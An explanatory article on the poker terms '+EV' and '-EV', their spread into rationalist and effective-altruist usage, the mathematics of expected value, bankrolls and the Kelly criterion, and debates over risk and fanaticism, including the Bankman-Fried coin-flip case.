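# "+EV" and "-EV": poker shorthand for expected value among rationalists and effective altruists

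## What do "+EV" and "-EV" mean, and how did they spread from poker?

In poker, "+EV" and "-EV" stand for positive and negative expected value. A +EV play makes money on average, and a -EV play loses it. Players pronounce the signs ("plus EV") and use the terms as adjectives, as in "a +EV call" or "a -EV bluff". Rationalists, who gathered around the website LessWrong and its essays on how to reason better, have adopted the terms for decisions of all kinds. So have some effective altruists, who look for the ways of giving and working that do the most good. The concept of expected value is centuries old, and many writers in both communities write the term in full.

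### Working out one hand

Expected value is an average in which likelier outcomes count for more. Multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, then add up the results:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

The mathematician Edward Thorp starts *Mathematical Expectation* with a $1 bet at even money on a fair coin. The bet's expected value is half of $1 plus half of −$1, which is $0, so it is neither +EV nor -EV.

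A poker hand needs a little more. Suppose the pot holds $150, including a bet that an opponent has just made, and staying in costs a player $50. Paying the $50 is a call; giving up the hand is a fold. The player thinks the hand will win 30% of the time, and to keep the sum simple nobody will bet again. Then:

EV of calling = 0.3 × $150 − 0.7 × $50 = $45 − $35 = +$10

The caller loses seven times in ten but still does better on average than someone who folds. Over a hundred such hands, thirty wins would bring in about $4,500 and seventy losses would cost about $3,500. No single hand pays the expected $10, because the player ends up either $150 ahead or $50 behind. The physicist Sean Carroll, introducing a podcast interview with the forecaster Nate Silver, called "expected value" a bad name because it is not the value anyone should expect on a given occasion.

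The call breaks even when the chance of winning, p, satisfies p × 150 = (1 − p) × 50, which gives 25%. The lecturer in a poker class from MIT OpenCourseWare teaches a rule for working this out at the table. A call is "plus EV" if the chance of winning is greater than the call divided by the pot after the call. Here that ratio is 50/200, or 25%.

Players estimate their chance of winning by counting the unseen cards that would help them. In the lecturer's main example, the player has four hearts with two cards to come, and nine hearts remain unseen. The lecturer puts the chance of completing the flush at 34%, though it is closer to 35% because 47 cards are unseen, not the 49 used on the slide. If the opponent had bet $100, making the pot $580 after the call, the player would need only a 17% chance to break even, and the call would be worth about $97. In the example, the opponent actually bets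 $370, so the final pot is $1,120, the player needs 33%, and the call is worth about $11 using the lecturer's figure. Both calls are +EV, but the second would be -EV if the estimate were a couple of percentage points too high.

### Judging the decision by what the player knew

When poker players say a call was +EV, they mean it was sound when it was made, whatever card came next. Poker Chip Forum's glossary associates +EV with a "good" decision and -EV with a "bad" one, and defines EV as the result of a play if someone made it thousands of times.

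*Card Player*'s *Am I Making a Good Bet Part Three* gives an example of this attitude. The columnist had put about $1,000 into a $2,100 pot with three nines, a hand that would win about 73% of the time against the opponent's cards, but the opponent drew a flush and won. The columnist multiplied 0.73 by $2,100, subtracted the $1,000 and counted the hand as roughly $500 earned. Players call such theoretical winnings "Sklansky bucks", after the poker writer David Sklansky. The practice is partly self-consolation, and the columnist recommends it as a guard against "tilt", the angry, reckless play that follows bad luck. It also has a statistical rationale. *Uncertainty is unpleasant and we work hard to talk it away* (2024), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, applies the poker principle "evaluate the strategy, not the play" to research, advising researchers to study the procedure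 that produced a finding as well as the finding itself.

Results can be a poor guide to whether a player's expected value is positive or negative. In *Fluctuation and the rigging of online poker*, Bob Dainauski (2002) simulated players who began with 100 small bets and took money off the table whenever they doubled it. Of 100,000 players with a loose, swingy style who lost one small bet an hour on average, almost 40% doubled their money at least once before going broke. About 17% of the tight players who won two small bets an hour on average went broke without ever doubling.

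Calling a losing bet +EV can excuse bad luck, but not bad estimation. If a more careful look at the $50 call would have put the chance of winning at 20%, the call was worth 0.2 × $150 − 0.8 × $50, or −$10, even if the player sincerely believed the chance was 30%.

Poker theory also uses "mistake" in a stricter sense, which can be confusing. Sklansky's "fundamental theorem of poker" holds that a player does worse whenever they play differently from how they would have played if they could see every opponent's cards. Suppose a player with a pair of nines faces a bet after an ace, a king and a ten have appeared. Folding is almost certainly right, because so many of the hands the opponent might hold are ahead. If the opponent in fact has only an eight and a seven, the fold was a mistake by the theorem, even though it was the best decision available to the player. When people call a play +EV or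 -EV, they are normally judging it only by the information the player had.

### Compared with what?

A plus sign means "better than the baseline", and in poker the baseline is folding, which counts as zero from the moment of decision. In another of the MIT lecturer's hands, the player has posted a compulsory $100 before seeing any cards and must decide whether to add another $100 to compete for a $400 pot. The chance of winning is about 40%, so calling is worth $60. Folding is worth zero, even though it leaves the player $100 poorer than before the hand, because the first $100 is gone either way.

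Outside poker, there is no set baseline to compare a choice against. Selling an old car for $6,000 is +EV for an owner who would otherwise scrap it, but -EV for one who has an offer of $7,000. Two people who agree on every probability and price can still disagree about whether a choice is +EV if they use different baselines.

A play can be +EV without being the best option. If the $50 call is worth +$10 but raising (betting more instead of merely matching the bet) would be worth +$25, calling still beats folding, but it gives up $15 compared with raising, and a good player would count it as an error. David Spanier (1995), in *Poker*, a newspaper column, retold an example from Sklansky in which a player holds a full house, a very strong hand, and someone ahead has bet. Raising will get one more bet out of that opponent but drive out the two players still to act. Calling will keep both of them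 in, and each will pay a bet. Raising is profitable here, but it is the wrong play because it gains one bet while calling gains two. A professional looks for the available play with the highest expected value, while "+EV" means only that a play's expected value is above zero.

### From Sklansky to the newsgroups

Sklansky's book *The Theory of Poker*, which first appeared under another title in 1978 and reached its final form in 1987, did much to teach players to think in terms of expected value. Spanier's account of the book uses the phrase "positive expectation". On this view, professionals should judge themselves by the hourly rate their play deserves rather than by whether they won that night. If three weak players each make eight bad £10 calls an hour, losing an average of £2 on each, they give away about £48 an hour in total, and four equally good opponents can expect about £12 each.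 Sklansky argued that players who think this way are earning rather than gambling in the traditional sense. Spanier found this a bit dry. He recalled watching Sklansky, just out of the world championship in Las Vegas, walk into the next room and throw away $1,000 in crazy play to vent his feelings.

It is not known who first shortened "positive expectation" to "+EV", but online gambling forums are a likely source and give some idea of the timing. The blackjack FAQ from rec.gambling (1994), an early internet discussion group, lists ten abbreviations but not EV, and its contributors wrote of the player's "edge" and "expected gain". Since the list covers only blackjack, it is weak evidence about poker. By August 2002 the signed form was in casual use on the poker newsgroup, where Dainauski referred to "small -EV" players in the write-up of his simulation. He explained what a small bet was and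 what a standard deviation measures, but not what EV meant, so he presumably expected his readers to know it.

From there the vocabulary spread to other people who take risks for a living. *Getting Schooled in Risk* (2013), a CFA Institute blog post for investment professionals, advises staying in the game until a hand with "serious positive EV" comes along. It adds that variance, the spread of results around their average, will ruin a player who bets too much, even one with an edge.

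### RationalPoker.com

In 2011 four LessWrong members, who posted as Louie, Zvi, Kevin and patrissimo, announced the soft launch of RationalPoker.com, a guide to online poker as rationality training. They argued that LessWrong readers knew a lot about cognitive biases but had no exercise to turn that knowledge into habits and no objective way to check whether it helped. They thought poker would provide both. In their view, once players knew a modest amount about the game, how rationally they played determined who won, so a reader who had really absorbed the site's lessons should have a strong advantage.

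Real money was part of the design. Louie said that losing play chips does not hurt enough to force anyone into discipline or honest beliefs, and Zvi observed that players behave very differently with one cent at stake than with nothing. In an exchange where nobody had to explain the terms, Louie also called it "epistemically irrational" to refuse +EV bets that involve a negligible part of one's wealth, and another member replied that poker might become +EV after practice, but that betting money was "certainly -EV" for a beginner.

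The founders also wanted to raise money for LessWrong and the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI, through affiliate commissions from readers who signed up for poker rooms using the site's links. The commissions would grow with the amount people played, whether or not they were winning. Kevin expected the sums to be negligible until the site "hooked a whale", meaning someone who plays a great deal for high stakes.

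Commenters raised many objections. One supplied numbers, which the announcement had almost entirely left out. A player who makes $50 an hour, twenty hours a week, earns a comfortable $50,000 a year, but perhaps only by staking $2,000 an hour and getting $2,050 back. With a margin that thin, someone who expects to be a winning player runs a high risk of being a losing one. Another commenter pointed out that the poker room keeps a share of the money, called the "rake", which makes the game -EV even for a player who is somewhat better than average. Others thought poker was an unhealthy way to spend time and objected that it is negative-sum, so the players as a group must lose. One commenter took the announcement's affiliate links for self-interested marketing, then admitted to having missed the sentence that disclosed where the money would go. Another said that the owners of two poker sites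 had stolen tens of millions of dollars from players, and Kevin promised to change the links.

The most important objections to the founders' thesis questioned whether poker is a good test of rationality. A commenter who won regularly at both poker and bridge said that a fine rationalist can be bad at cards and a "nutty" person very good at them, since so much depends on the mathematics of the game and on long practice. Kevin then defended a milder claim, that rationalists are more likely to become winning players than an ordinary student who barely passed calculus. Poker also gives slow feedback. By one estimate, a respectable winning player needs about 100,000 hands, or 200 hours at several tables at once, before the results clearly stand out from luck. Patrissimo replied that this is only a month or two of steady play, which is fair, but it is still a long time to wait to find out whether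 one's reasoning is good. One reader asked how the founders would tell whether the site had improved anyone's play or had merely attracted people who were already good. Kevin answered that they would publish the revenue once it was interesting, but revenue could not have answered the question, because a site that only recruited good players would have earned commissions just as well.

### Effective altruists and poker professionals

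Effective altruists learned the idea partly from books. The philosopher William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, used bets to explain expected value to general readers in *Doing Good Better* (2015) and again in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Bets are useful examples because readers can check the arithmetic before they apply it to charities or the far future, where the probabilities are much harder to estimate. MacAskill writes "expected value" in full, so these books spread the concept more than the slang.

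Poker professionals brought the slang into effective altruism. In 2014 several of them, including Liv Boeree, Igor Kurganov and Philipp Gruissem, helped to found Raising for Effective Giving, a charity that asked players to pledge a share of their winnings to causes it judged highly effective. The charity put people who had spent years calculating the expected value of calls and folds in regular contact with people trying to calculate the expected value of donations.

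### The dialect of the River

In *On the Edge* (2024), Nate Silver, who played poker for a living before he became known for election forecasts, treated all these people as members of one culture. He called it "the River", a loose community of gamblers, venture capitalists, cryptocurrency traders, rationalists and effective altruists that includes Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The book ends with a glossary, "How to Speak Riverian", which presents their vocabulary as a dialect. According to *The Bookmaker*, a review in *The Point*, Silver regards being an "expected-value maximizer" as the crucial trait of a Riverian.

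The reviewer's own example is a bet on the 2016 American presidential election that pays the bettor $500 if Donald Trump wins and loses them $100 if he doesn't. A bettor who gives Trump a 2% chance expects to lose $88 on average, while one who accepts the 29% in Silver's forecast expects to gain $74. The same bet is therefore -EV under the first forecast and +EV under the second. Silver told Carroll that his poker friends were pleased with the forecast because they saw a chance to bet on Trump at good odds, while nearly everyone else he knew thought he was an idiot for it. Trump's victory did not prove the poker players right about the 29%. Silver conceded that it would take hundreds of elections to learn whether he is any good at forecasting them, whereas a poker player can see thousands of hands. He also said that people deserve more latitude in how they weigh risk when a choice comes only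 once, such as a divorce or an irreversible medical procedure.

Zvi Mowshowitz, the Zvi of RationalPoker.com, reviewed the book and was convinced that the River is real and that he belonged to it. He wrote that its members are not afraid of risk but try to take only risks that are +EV. They can still be risk-averse, risk-neutral or even fond of risk. In this usage, Riverians consider a gamble only if it is +EV, and their temperament determines how much risk they accept beyond that. This rule is looser than maximizing expected value, but the two are easy to confuse because they share a vocabulary.

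By 2025 LessWrong members were applying the vocabulary to life in general without treating this as new. That year a trader and former poker player posted an essay there drawing two lessons from the game, to stay out of weak hands altogether and to bet heavily on the rare excellent one. The author's examples of excellent hands included a best friend and a trading firm. A commenter warned against "results-oriented thinking", arguing that if a decision was +EV at the time, its outcome is irrelevant and the only reason to reconsider it is new information that one should have had in advance.

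This is correct for a hand of poker with known odds, since losing one pot reveals nothing about the deck. In a business or a relationship, the person deciding also has to guess the odds, and the outcome is some evidence of how good the guess was. One failure is weak evidence. But a founder who gives each of ten unrelated ventures a 30% chance of success and sees all ten fail should suspect that the estimates were too high, because if they were right, this would happen only about 3% of the time.

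## When is a +EV bet a bad bet?

A bettor can have every probability right and still be wise to refuse a +EV bet. The expected value may be calculated in chips when the bettor wants a prize. The stake may be too large a share of what the bettor owns. Or the bettor may give bad outcomes more weight than an expected-value calculation does. Poker players discuss the first problem by distinguishing "chip EV" from "dollar EV", and the second by warning one another about variance and "bankroll management". They have no accepted name for the third, disliking risk for its own sake, and philosophers disagree about whether it is a good reason to refuse a bet.

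### Chips and prizes

In a satellite, a tournament whose prizes are seats in a bigger one, everyone who survives long enough wins the same prize. Suppose a seat is worth $10,000 and a player who folds is 98% sure of getting one. An opponent bets everything, and the player has an 80% chance of winning the hand but will be eliminated if they call and lose. Calling gains a lot of chips on average, but it cuts the chance of a seat from 98% to at most 80%, which lowers the player's expected winnings by at least $1,800.

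In MIT's *Case 3* (2015), a poker class exercise, eight players remain for seven $10,000 tickets. The player holds two aces, the best starting hand, and an opponent who could hold any two cards has gone all-in. Calling gains 74,400 chips on average, more than the 48,000 the player has left. But calling is worth $8,492 in prize money and folding is worth $9,445, so calling is a $953 mistake.

Players estimate the dollar value of their chips with the Independent Chip Model. It assumes everyone is equally skilled and sets each player's chance of finishing first equal to their share of the chips. For second place, it removes the winner and applies the same rule to the remaining players, then repeats this for each lower place. Multiplying a player's chance of finishing in each place by the prize for that place, then adding the results, gives their expected winnings.

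Matt Matros faced this decision at a real table and described it in *My Confrontation With the Beast*, in *Card Player*. Seven players were left for six seats worth $5,150 each, and seventh place paid $2,100. The model gave Matros a 93.6% chance of a seat. Then an opponent with slightly more chips went all-in, and Matros had two aces, which he estimated would win 84% of the time. On those figures, calling costs about $290 on average. Matros suspected that folding was better but called anyway, after 12 hours of poker on three hours of sleep, because he thought it would be unforgivable to fold aces and lose later with a worse hand. The opponent had an ace and a five, and Matros won. His aces were only a 92% favorite against that hand, so folding would still have been slightly better.

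Some players take this lesson too far. In *Card Player*'s *Big Fold in a Satellite*, Jonathan Little discussed a player who held two kings when about 70 people remained for 19 seats. Many amateurs would fold to avoid going broke. Little estimated that the kings had a 57% to 63% chance of winning against the opponent's likely hands. He called folding a serious mistake because nobody was close to a seat and the player still needed chips.

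Money raises the same problem, because a second $100,000 usually does less for a person than the first. Economists therefore often work with expected utility, which averages how much the outcomes matter to the person choosing. One common assumption is that every doubling of wealth matters equally. Suppose someone with $100,000 in total can flip a coin to gain $110,000 or lose $90,000. The flip is +EV in dollars, with an average gain of $10,000. But a win is only slightly more than one doubling, while a loss is more than three halvings. On this assumption, the flip is -EV in utility, and taking it is as bad as trading the $100,000 for a guaranteed sum of about $46,000.

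### Variance and bankrolls

Even a player who counts the right thing can go broke making +EV bets. In *Variance*, the professional player Phil Galfond considers someone who wins an average of five big blinds per 100 hands in a small casino game (the big blind is a compulsory bet, here $3). This player has a 13% chance of being behind after a year of about 25,000 hands, and a 2.5% chance after three years.

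Galfond advises players not to turn down +EV plays to smooth their results. Cautious play might reduce the standard deviation, a measure of spread, from 70 big blinds per 100 hands to 50. But if it also reduces the win rate from five big blinds to two, the chance of a losing year doubles to 26%.

Players can protect themselves by choosing a smaller game instead. A common rule for cash games is to keep a bankroll of at least 2,000 big blinds, or 20 times the most a player can usually bring to the table. In Galfond's game that is $6,000, so an all-in bet with two aces risks $300, or 5% of the bankroll. The player can make that bet without worrying much about losing. With a small bankroll, a few losses can leave a player without the money to keep making good bets, as happened to the winning players who went broke in Dainauski's simulation.

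### The Kelly criterion

In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out how much of a bankroll to stake if the aim is to make it grow as fast as possible in the long run. Take an even-money bet that wins with probability p, and a bettor who stakes the same fraction f of the bankroll every round. A win multiplies the bankroll by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over many rounds the share of wins settles near p. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, and the average growth per round, as Hakobyan and Lototsky (2025), in *Optimal Betting*, write it, is:

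g(f) = p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

Growth is fastest where the slope of this curve is zero:

p/(1 + f) = (1 − p)/(1 − f), so f = 2p − 1

A bettor with a 60% chance of winning should therefore stake 20% of the bankroll, and one with a 51% chance should stake 2%.

Staking more on a +EV bet raises the average result but can make the typical result worse. Suppose a bettor has a 60% chance of winning an even-money bet and stakes half the bankroll each round. The average bankroll grows by 10% a round, since 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.1. But one win and one loss turn $100 into $75, and the typical bankroll shrinks by about 3.3% a round. After 100 rounds, 60 wins, the most likely number, would turn $1,000 into about $33. The average would be almost $14 million, nearly all of it from rare runs with far more wins. Staking 20% each round would have turned $1,000 into about $7,500 with the same 60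 wins.

Many bettors stake less than the Kelly fraction, and *The Kelly Criterion And Utility Function Optimisation For Stochastic Binary Games* (2025) gives the reason that they may have overestimated their edge. If the true chance of winning is 55%, a bettor who believes it is 60% and stakes 20% will not grow the bankroll. Staking too little does less harm. If the true chance is 60%, staking half the Kelly fraction still gives about three quarters of the maximum growth.

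The other reason is that full Kelly betting is a rough ride even when the odds are known. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, reports a simulation in which bettors began with $1,000 and made 700 bets, each with an expected profit of 14% of the stake. These are the results of 1,000 runs:

| | Full Kelly | Half Kelly |
| --- | --- | --- |
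| Median final wealth | $17,269 | $8,043 |
| Runs ending above $100,000 | 166 | 1 |
| Runs that did not end ahead | 130 | 46 |
| Final wealth in the worst run | $18 | $145 |

One bettor who staked the full Kelly amount had lost 98% of their money after 700 favorable bets. Hakobyan and Lototsky calculate that, for a bet that wins 75% of the time, halving the Kelly stake cuts growth by about 30% but raises the ratio of growth to its fluctuations by about 60%.

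Kelly's result assumes that the bettor knows the odds, reinvests the winnings and faces a long run of similar bets. *Optimal sports betting strategies in practice* (2021) calls these assumptions considerably unrealistic but adds that modified versions are widespread among bettors. The economist Paul Samuelson objected that maximizing growth amounts to maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth, and not everyone values money that way. Ziemba agrees but still defends the method as useful in practice.

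Some effective altruists have argued that people who value every life equally should be willing to stake everything. In one example, a fatal parasite has infected all 1,024 residents of a town, and a donor has one gold coin, enough to cure one of them. A pharmacist offers double-or-nothing bets that the donor wins 51% of the time. Staking everything ten times in a row gives each resident a 1 in 840 chance of survival, compared with 1 in 1,024 without betting. But a commenter pointed out that if the donor could bet in hundredths of a coin, as often as they liked, they could save the whole town with a probability above 94% by keeping bets close to the Kelly size. So the all-or-nothing strategy looks good only if the donor can't make smaller bets or has time for only a few.

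### Disliking risk itself

*Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, by the philosopher Michael Zhao, gives a game-show example that avoids both of these problems. A contestant has won $50,000 for a charity that buys mosquito nets at $5 each, and each net does as much good as the last. The contestant can walk away or try a final question, with a 10% chance of raising the total to $1 million and a 90% chance of losing everything. Trying is worth $100,000 on average. The good done is proportional to the money, and there is no later round to save it for, yet many people would walk away, and that seems permissible.

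The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory on which this caution can be rational. For a gamble with two outcomes, its value is:

worst outcome + r(p) × (best outcome − worst outcome)

Here p is the probability of the best outcome, and r is a "risk function" that sets how much weight the chooser gives that probability. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance gets a weight of 25%, and a 10% chance gets 1%. For gambles with more outcomes, the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives a formula that starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each improvement, weighted by r of the probability of doing at least that well.

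For the $50 call into a $150 pot, a player with r(p) = p² values the call at −50 + p² × 200 dollars. This is positive only if the chance of winning is more than 50%, instead of the usual 25%. At the 30% in the original example, the call is worth −$32 to this player.

Buchak (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, discusses someone choosing between an ordinary job, worth 1 unit of utility, and a musical career with a 10% chance of success, where success is worth 21 and failure 0. The musical career has an expected utility of 2.1, so it is the better choice under standard theory. If the chance of success is instead weighted by r(p) = p², the career is worth only 0.21, and the job is better. These numbers are already in utility, so the caution can't come from the diminishing value of money. Defenders of standard theory reply that utility already reflects how much each outcome matters, so marking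 the gamble down again counts the same caution twice. Buchak separates how much someone values each outcome from how much they care about things going badly.

The most widely discussed objection is that people who follow such rules will change their minds partway through a plan. Suppose a coin flip wins $200 or loses $100. Someone with r(p) = p² values one flip at −100 + 0.25 × 300, or −$25, and refuses it. They value a package of three flips at about +$9 and accept it. But after two flips they value the last one at −$25 and want to quit, whether they are ahead or behind. Critics also object that people with these preferences will sometimes turn down free information.

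### Do the risks average out?

The package of three flips is attractive because wins and losses partly cancel, and a longer series would be safer still. Silver made a related point to Carroll about a startup with a 95% chance of failing and a small chance of returning a thousand times the investment. It is a good bet for a venture capitalist, who can back hundreds of companies, but perhaps not for the founder, who will probably waste ten years. Some effective altruists think they are in the investor's position, because they care about the total good that everyone does.

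Abraham Rowe questioned this way of thinking on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. He imagined an action with ten equally likely results, of which six do 1 unit of harm, three do nothing and one does 7 units of good. Its expected value is +0.1, but it has a 60% chance of making things worse. Rowe also compared a harmless option with an expected value of +9.9999 to one with an expected value of +10 and a 20% chance of causing harm. He doubted that the extra 0.0001 justified the risk.

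Rethink Priorities, a research organization whose work Rowe recommended, separates several attitudes that people tend to lump together as risk aversion. Some people most want to avoid the worst states of the world. Others want to avoid having no effect or making things worse, which is closest to Rowe's concern, and others distrust bets with unclear probabilities. These attitudes can lead people to opposite choices. Those who fear the worst outcomes have reason to favor helping insects, since trillions of them may be suffering, while those who fear achieving nothing have reason to favor helping humans, who are certainly able to benefit.

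One commenter answered Rowe with a portfolio argument that gets the arithmetic wrong. If 1,000 people independently choose the riskier option, the commenter reasoned, about 800 will succeed, for +8,000, and 200 will do harm. The commenter thought the total would far exceed what everyone would achieve by playing safe. But Rowe's +10 is already an average that includes the harm, so 1,000 risky choices are worth 10,000 and 1,000 safe ones are worth 9,999.9, a difference of 0.1. If +10 were only the payoff from success, as the figure of 8,000 implies, the risky choices would total less than 8,000 and the safe ones would be much better.

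Pooling can still make net harm less likely. If five people independently take Rowe's ten-outcome action, there is a 59% chance that they do more harm than good overall, because they need at least one big success and will usually get none. With 1,000 people, the chance falls to about 9%, but it stays at 60% if all 1,000 actions depend on the same uncertain fact.

The commenter accepted that the argument fails for correlated bets, and also for foundations, governments and other actors so large that nobody else's successes could offset their failures. Rowe worried about people who think it 52% likely that certain animals have lives not worth living and conclude that they should drastically reduce the animals' numbers, among others. Their bets are correlated because they all depend on the same judgment about the animals' lives. Another commenter doubted that most effective altruist projects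 are independent, since a few funders decide which ones go ahead. The argument works better for small donors. Someone who supplies a thousandth of a cause's money and stakes their whole contribution on a 51% double-or-nothing bet risks 0.1% of the cause's bankroll, well under the Kelly limit of 2%. But if many donors make the same bet, their combined stake can easily exceed that limit.

Some writers go further and argue that altruists should ignore risk. Snowden (2015), in *Does risk aversion give an agent with purely altruistic preferences…*, concludes that risk aversion is unjustified when preferences are altruistic, so a donor making a single gift should choose one charity. Zhao reaches a similar view by considering long series of decisions. In his main example, an official chooses between a treatment that has a 50% chance of saving 1,000 people and otherwise saves nobody, and one that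 is certain to save 400. Over 100 independent repetitions, the gamble saves fewer people than the certain treatment only about 1.8% of the time (Zhao gives 2.8%, which includes ties). The gamble's expected advantage grows in proportion to the number of repetitions, but the spread of outcomes grows only with the square root of that number.

Zhao argues that over any long enough series of independent choices, even if the choices differ, nearly everyone would prefer to take the option with the higher expected value every time, as long as no single choice dominates the rest. The exceptions are extremely cautious people, such as someone who would rather lose $5 for certain than face a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $10.

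Getting from a preference about the series to a duty in a single case takes another step. Zhao thinks people should stick to the plan they prefer overall, because someone who plays safe each time ends up with the series they wanted to avoid. He applies the same reasoning to groups, arguing that an official who wants all officials to gamble but plays safe personally is claiming an unjustified exemption. This is the weakest part of the argument, because one official's choice may not affect what the others do, and patients in one city are no better off when a gamble succeeds in another.

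Zhao limits his conclusion to actions that don't impose a risk of harm on people, so it doesn't settle Rowe's example with the 20% chance of harm. He concedes that a person near the end of life may have too few decisions left for the risks to average out. The argument also fails when one decision has higher stakes than all the others combined, since later successes couldn't make up for a loss.

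## Should anyone accept a +EV gamble that almost always ends in disaster?

In January 2022, ten months before FTX collapsed, the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Sam Bankman-Fried for his podcast, Conversations with Tyler. In the episode, *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), Cowen asked whether someone who wants as much welfare in the world as possible should be risk-neutral about it. Bankman-Fried said he felt very strongly that they should. Cowen then proposed a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears. He asked whether Bankman-Fried would play, and keep playing double or nothing.

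Bankman-Fried first wanted to know that the two Earths could not interact, because copying the Earth might not double the value if humanity would eventually have settled the second planet anyway. He also wondered how a player could know that the offer was real, but agreed to set that aside. He never plainly said yes, but when Cowen suggested that repeated play would end in nonexistence, he replied that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence", which most people have taken as acceptance. He was less confident about infinite values, and said that nobody he knew of had thought about them and come away happy.

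The game is +EV on every flip, since 0.51 × 2 = 1.02 Earths. This is what happens to a player who decides in advance how many times to flip:

| Flips | Chance that anything survives | Earths if it does | Expected number of Earths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 1 in 840 | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 100 | 1 in 1.75 × 10²⁹ | 1.27 × 10³⁰ | 7.2 |

Each extra flip raises the expected number of Earths by 2%, so a player who cares only about that number never has a reason to stop, even though a player who never stops is certain to lose everything eventually.

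Cowen was alluding to the St. Petersburg paradox, which the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli posed in 1713. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible ending adds $1 to the expected value (½ × $2, ¼ × $4, and so on), so the total is infinite and a risk-neutral player should pay any price to play. Yet someone who pays $1,000 has only a 1 in 512 chance of coming out ahead. If every doubling of money matters equally and we ignore the player's other wealth, the game is worth the same as a guaranteed $4. But the writer Sarah Constantin points out in *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad* that prizes that grow fast enough make the value infinite again. Cowen's game is harsher than Bernoulli's, because Bernoulli's player keeps the prize when the run of heads ends.

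### The coin flip in court

Caroline Ellison, who had run Bankman-Fried's trading firm Alameda Research, testified against him in October 2023. The Block's *Inside the trial* (2023) reports her saying that he called himself "truly risk neutral" and would flip a coin that destroyed the world on tails, as long as heads made it more than twice as good. In a courtroom reporter's notes, which appear in Marginal Revolution's *Blast from the past, SBF edition*, Ellison said Bankman-Fried thought risk was "OK if positive EV".

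Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison in March 2024. According to Axios' *It haunts me every day* (2024), Kaplan called the coin flip a "leitmotif" of his judgment of the case and said that "expected value" could just as easily be called cost-benefit analysis. Blockworks' *SBF's ambitions went too far, judge says when handing down 25-year sentence* quotes him describing a man who would flip a coin for the survival of civilization if the odds of avoiding catastrophe were "imperceptibly greater". His description leaves out that a win would double what is at stake, which is the only reason the bet is +EV. No expected-value maximizer would risk the Earth for a 51% chance of just keeping it. Kaplan also said, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), that Bankman-Fried had weighed the risk of getting caught against the chance of large gains.

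Bankman-Fried would have been just as guilty of fraud if he had put all the customer money he took in government bonds. He told customers that their money was safe while moving billions of dollars of it to Alameda, and by Kaplan's count they lost about $8 billion (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*). In June 2026, the appeals court rejected his argument that the jury should have heard evidence that his investments were sound and that people would get their money back. The judges held that he had defrauded customers as soon as he transferred their money, however strongly he believed he could return it (ABC News, 2026, *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court*).

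People disagree about whether Bankman-Fried's attitude to risk caused the collapse. In *SBF, extreme risk-taking, expected value, and effective altruism*, Vipul Naik (2022) argues that this attitude was key to the collapse and that effective altruists had encouraged it. Bankman-Fried told Stanford students who planned to earn money for charity that they were almost certainly not being ambitious enough if they put their chance of reaching their target above 30%. An interviewer from the careers organization 80,000 Hours suggested to him that staking $10 billion on an even chance of $20 billion would be madness for an individual but "not so crazy" for an altruist. Naik does not claim that effective altruism encourages dishonesty. He admits he knows very little about how the companies operated, so his case rests mainly on what Bankman-Fried and his admirers said in public.

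Ellison's testimony is better evidence because it concerns an actual decision. In late 2021 she prepared an analysis showing that billions of dollars in new venture investments would make Alameda significantly riskier, and Bankman-Fried went ahead anyway. That doesn't show he was acting on a theory about expected value, since a founder who overrated his investments would have done the same.

### Is the player making a mistake?

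Constantin thinks Bankman-Fried was wrong even by his own standards. He argued that the world's problems are so expensive that a donor's second billion dollars does as much good as the first. Constantin replies that large donors fund the best projects first, so each extra billion does less good. She also objects to his use of FTX as an example of risk-neutral thinking. He had given the company at most a 20% chance of success, but a one-in-five chance of building a business that earns hundreds of millions of dollars a year would attract almost any entrepreneur, even a cautious one.

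These are good objections to gambling with a charitable fortune, but they don't settle Cowen's game, where the prize is a second Earth instead of money. Constantin makes the usual complaint against overbetting, that ruin is virtually certain and only lucky runs keep the average up. That is true, but it doesn't mean the player has miscalculated the expected value. Constantin says that the winning runs have a probability of zero, but a commenter pointed out that outcomes with zero probability would add nothing to the expected value. The chance of survival is still above zero after ten flips, or 100. After ten, the player has a 1 in 840 chance of 1,024 Earths, and the disagreement is about whether that can make up for the probable loss of this one.

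Defenders of the bet reply that the example is misleading because nobody can picture doubled value. Doubling everything good about the world, including its whole future, would take far more than doubling the population. One defender suggested a world in which nobody ages and people are almost immune to suffering. On this view, anyone who isn't tempted hasn't been offered enough. After five or ten wins, the next prize would be unimaginable. Eventually the world might be so good that nothing could double its value, and then even an expected-value maximizer would stop.

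This reply answers people who refuse the flip because they think a second Earth would be worth less than the first. For them the flip may be -EV, and a better prize might change their minds. The reply doesn't answer people who agree that the prize is twice as good but still refuse to risk everything for it.

### Fanaticism

A plan to flip 100 times is equivalent to a single gamble with a tiny chance of an unimaginably large prize. Philosophers call the willingness to take such gambles "fanaticism". *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) defines it roughly as the view that, for any modest good and any probability above zero, however small, some prize is so large that this chance of winning it is better than getting the modest good for certain.

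Anyone who maximizes expected value and sees no limit to how good outcomes can be has to accept fanaticism, but fanaticism is a weaker commitment. A fanatic could turn down Cowen's offer and demand ten new Earths before risking this one on a 51% chance of winning.

In Wilkinson's main example, a donor can give $2,000 to a malaria charity and save one life for certain, or fund research into a form of matter that might someday run human minds. The research has perhaps a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives. Expected-value maximizers should fund the research, even if the malaria charity could save a billion people with the same money.

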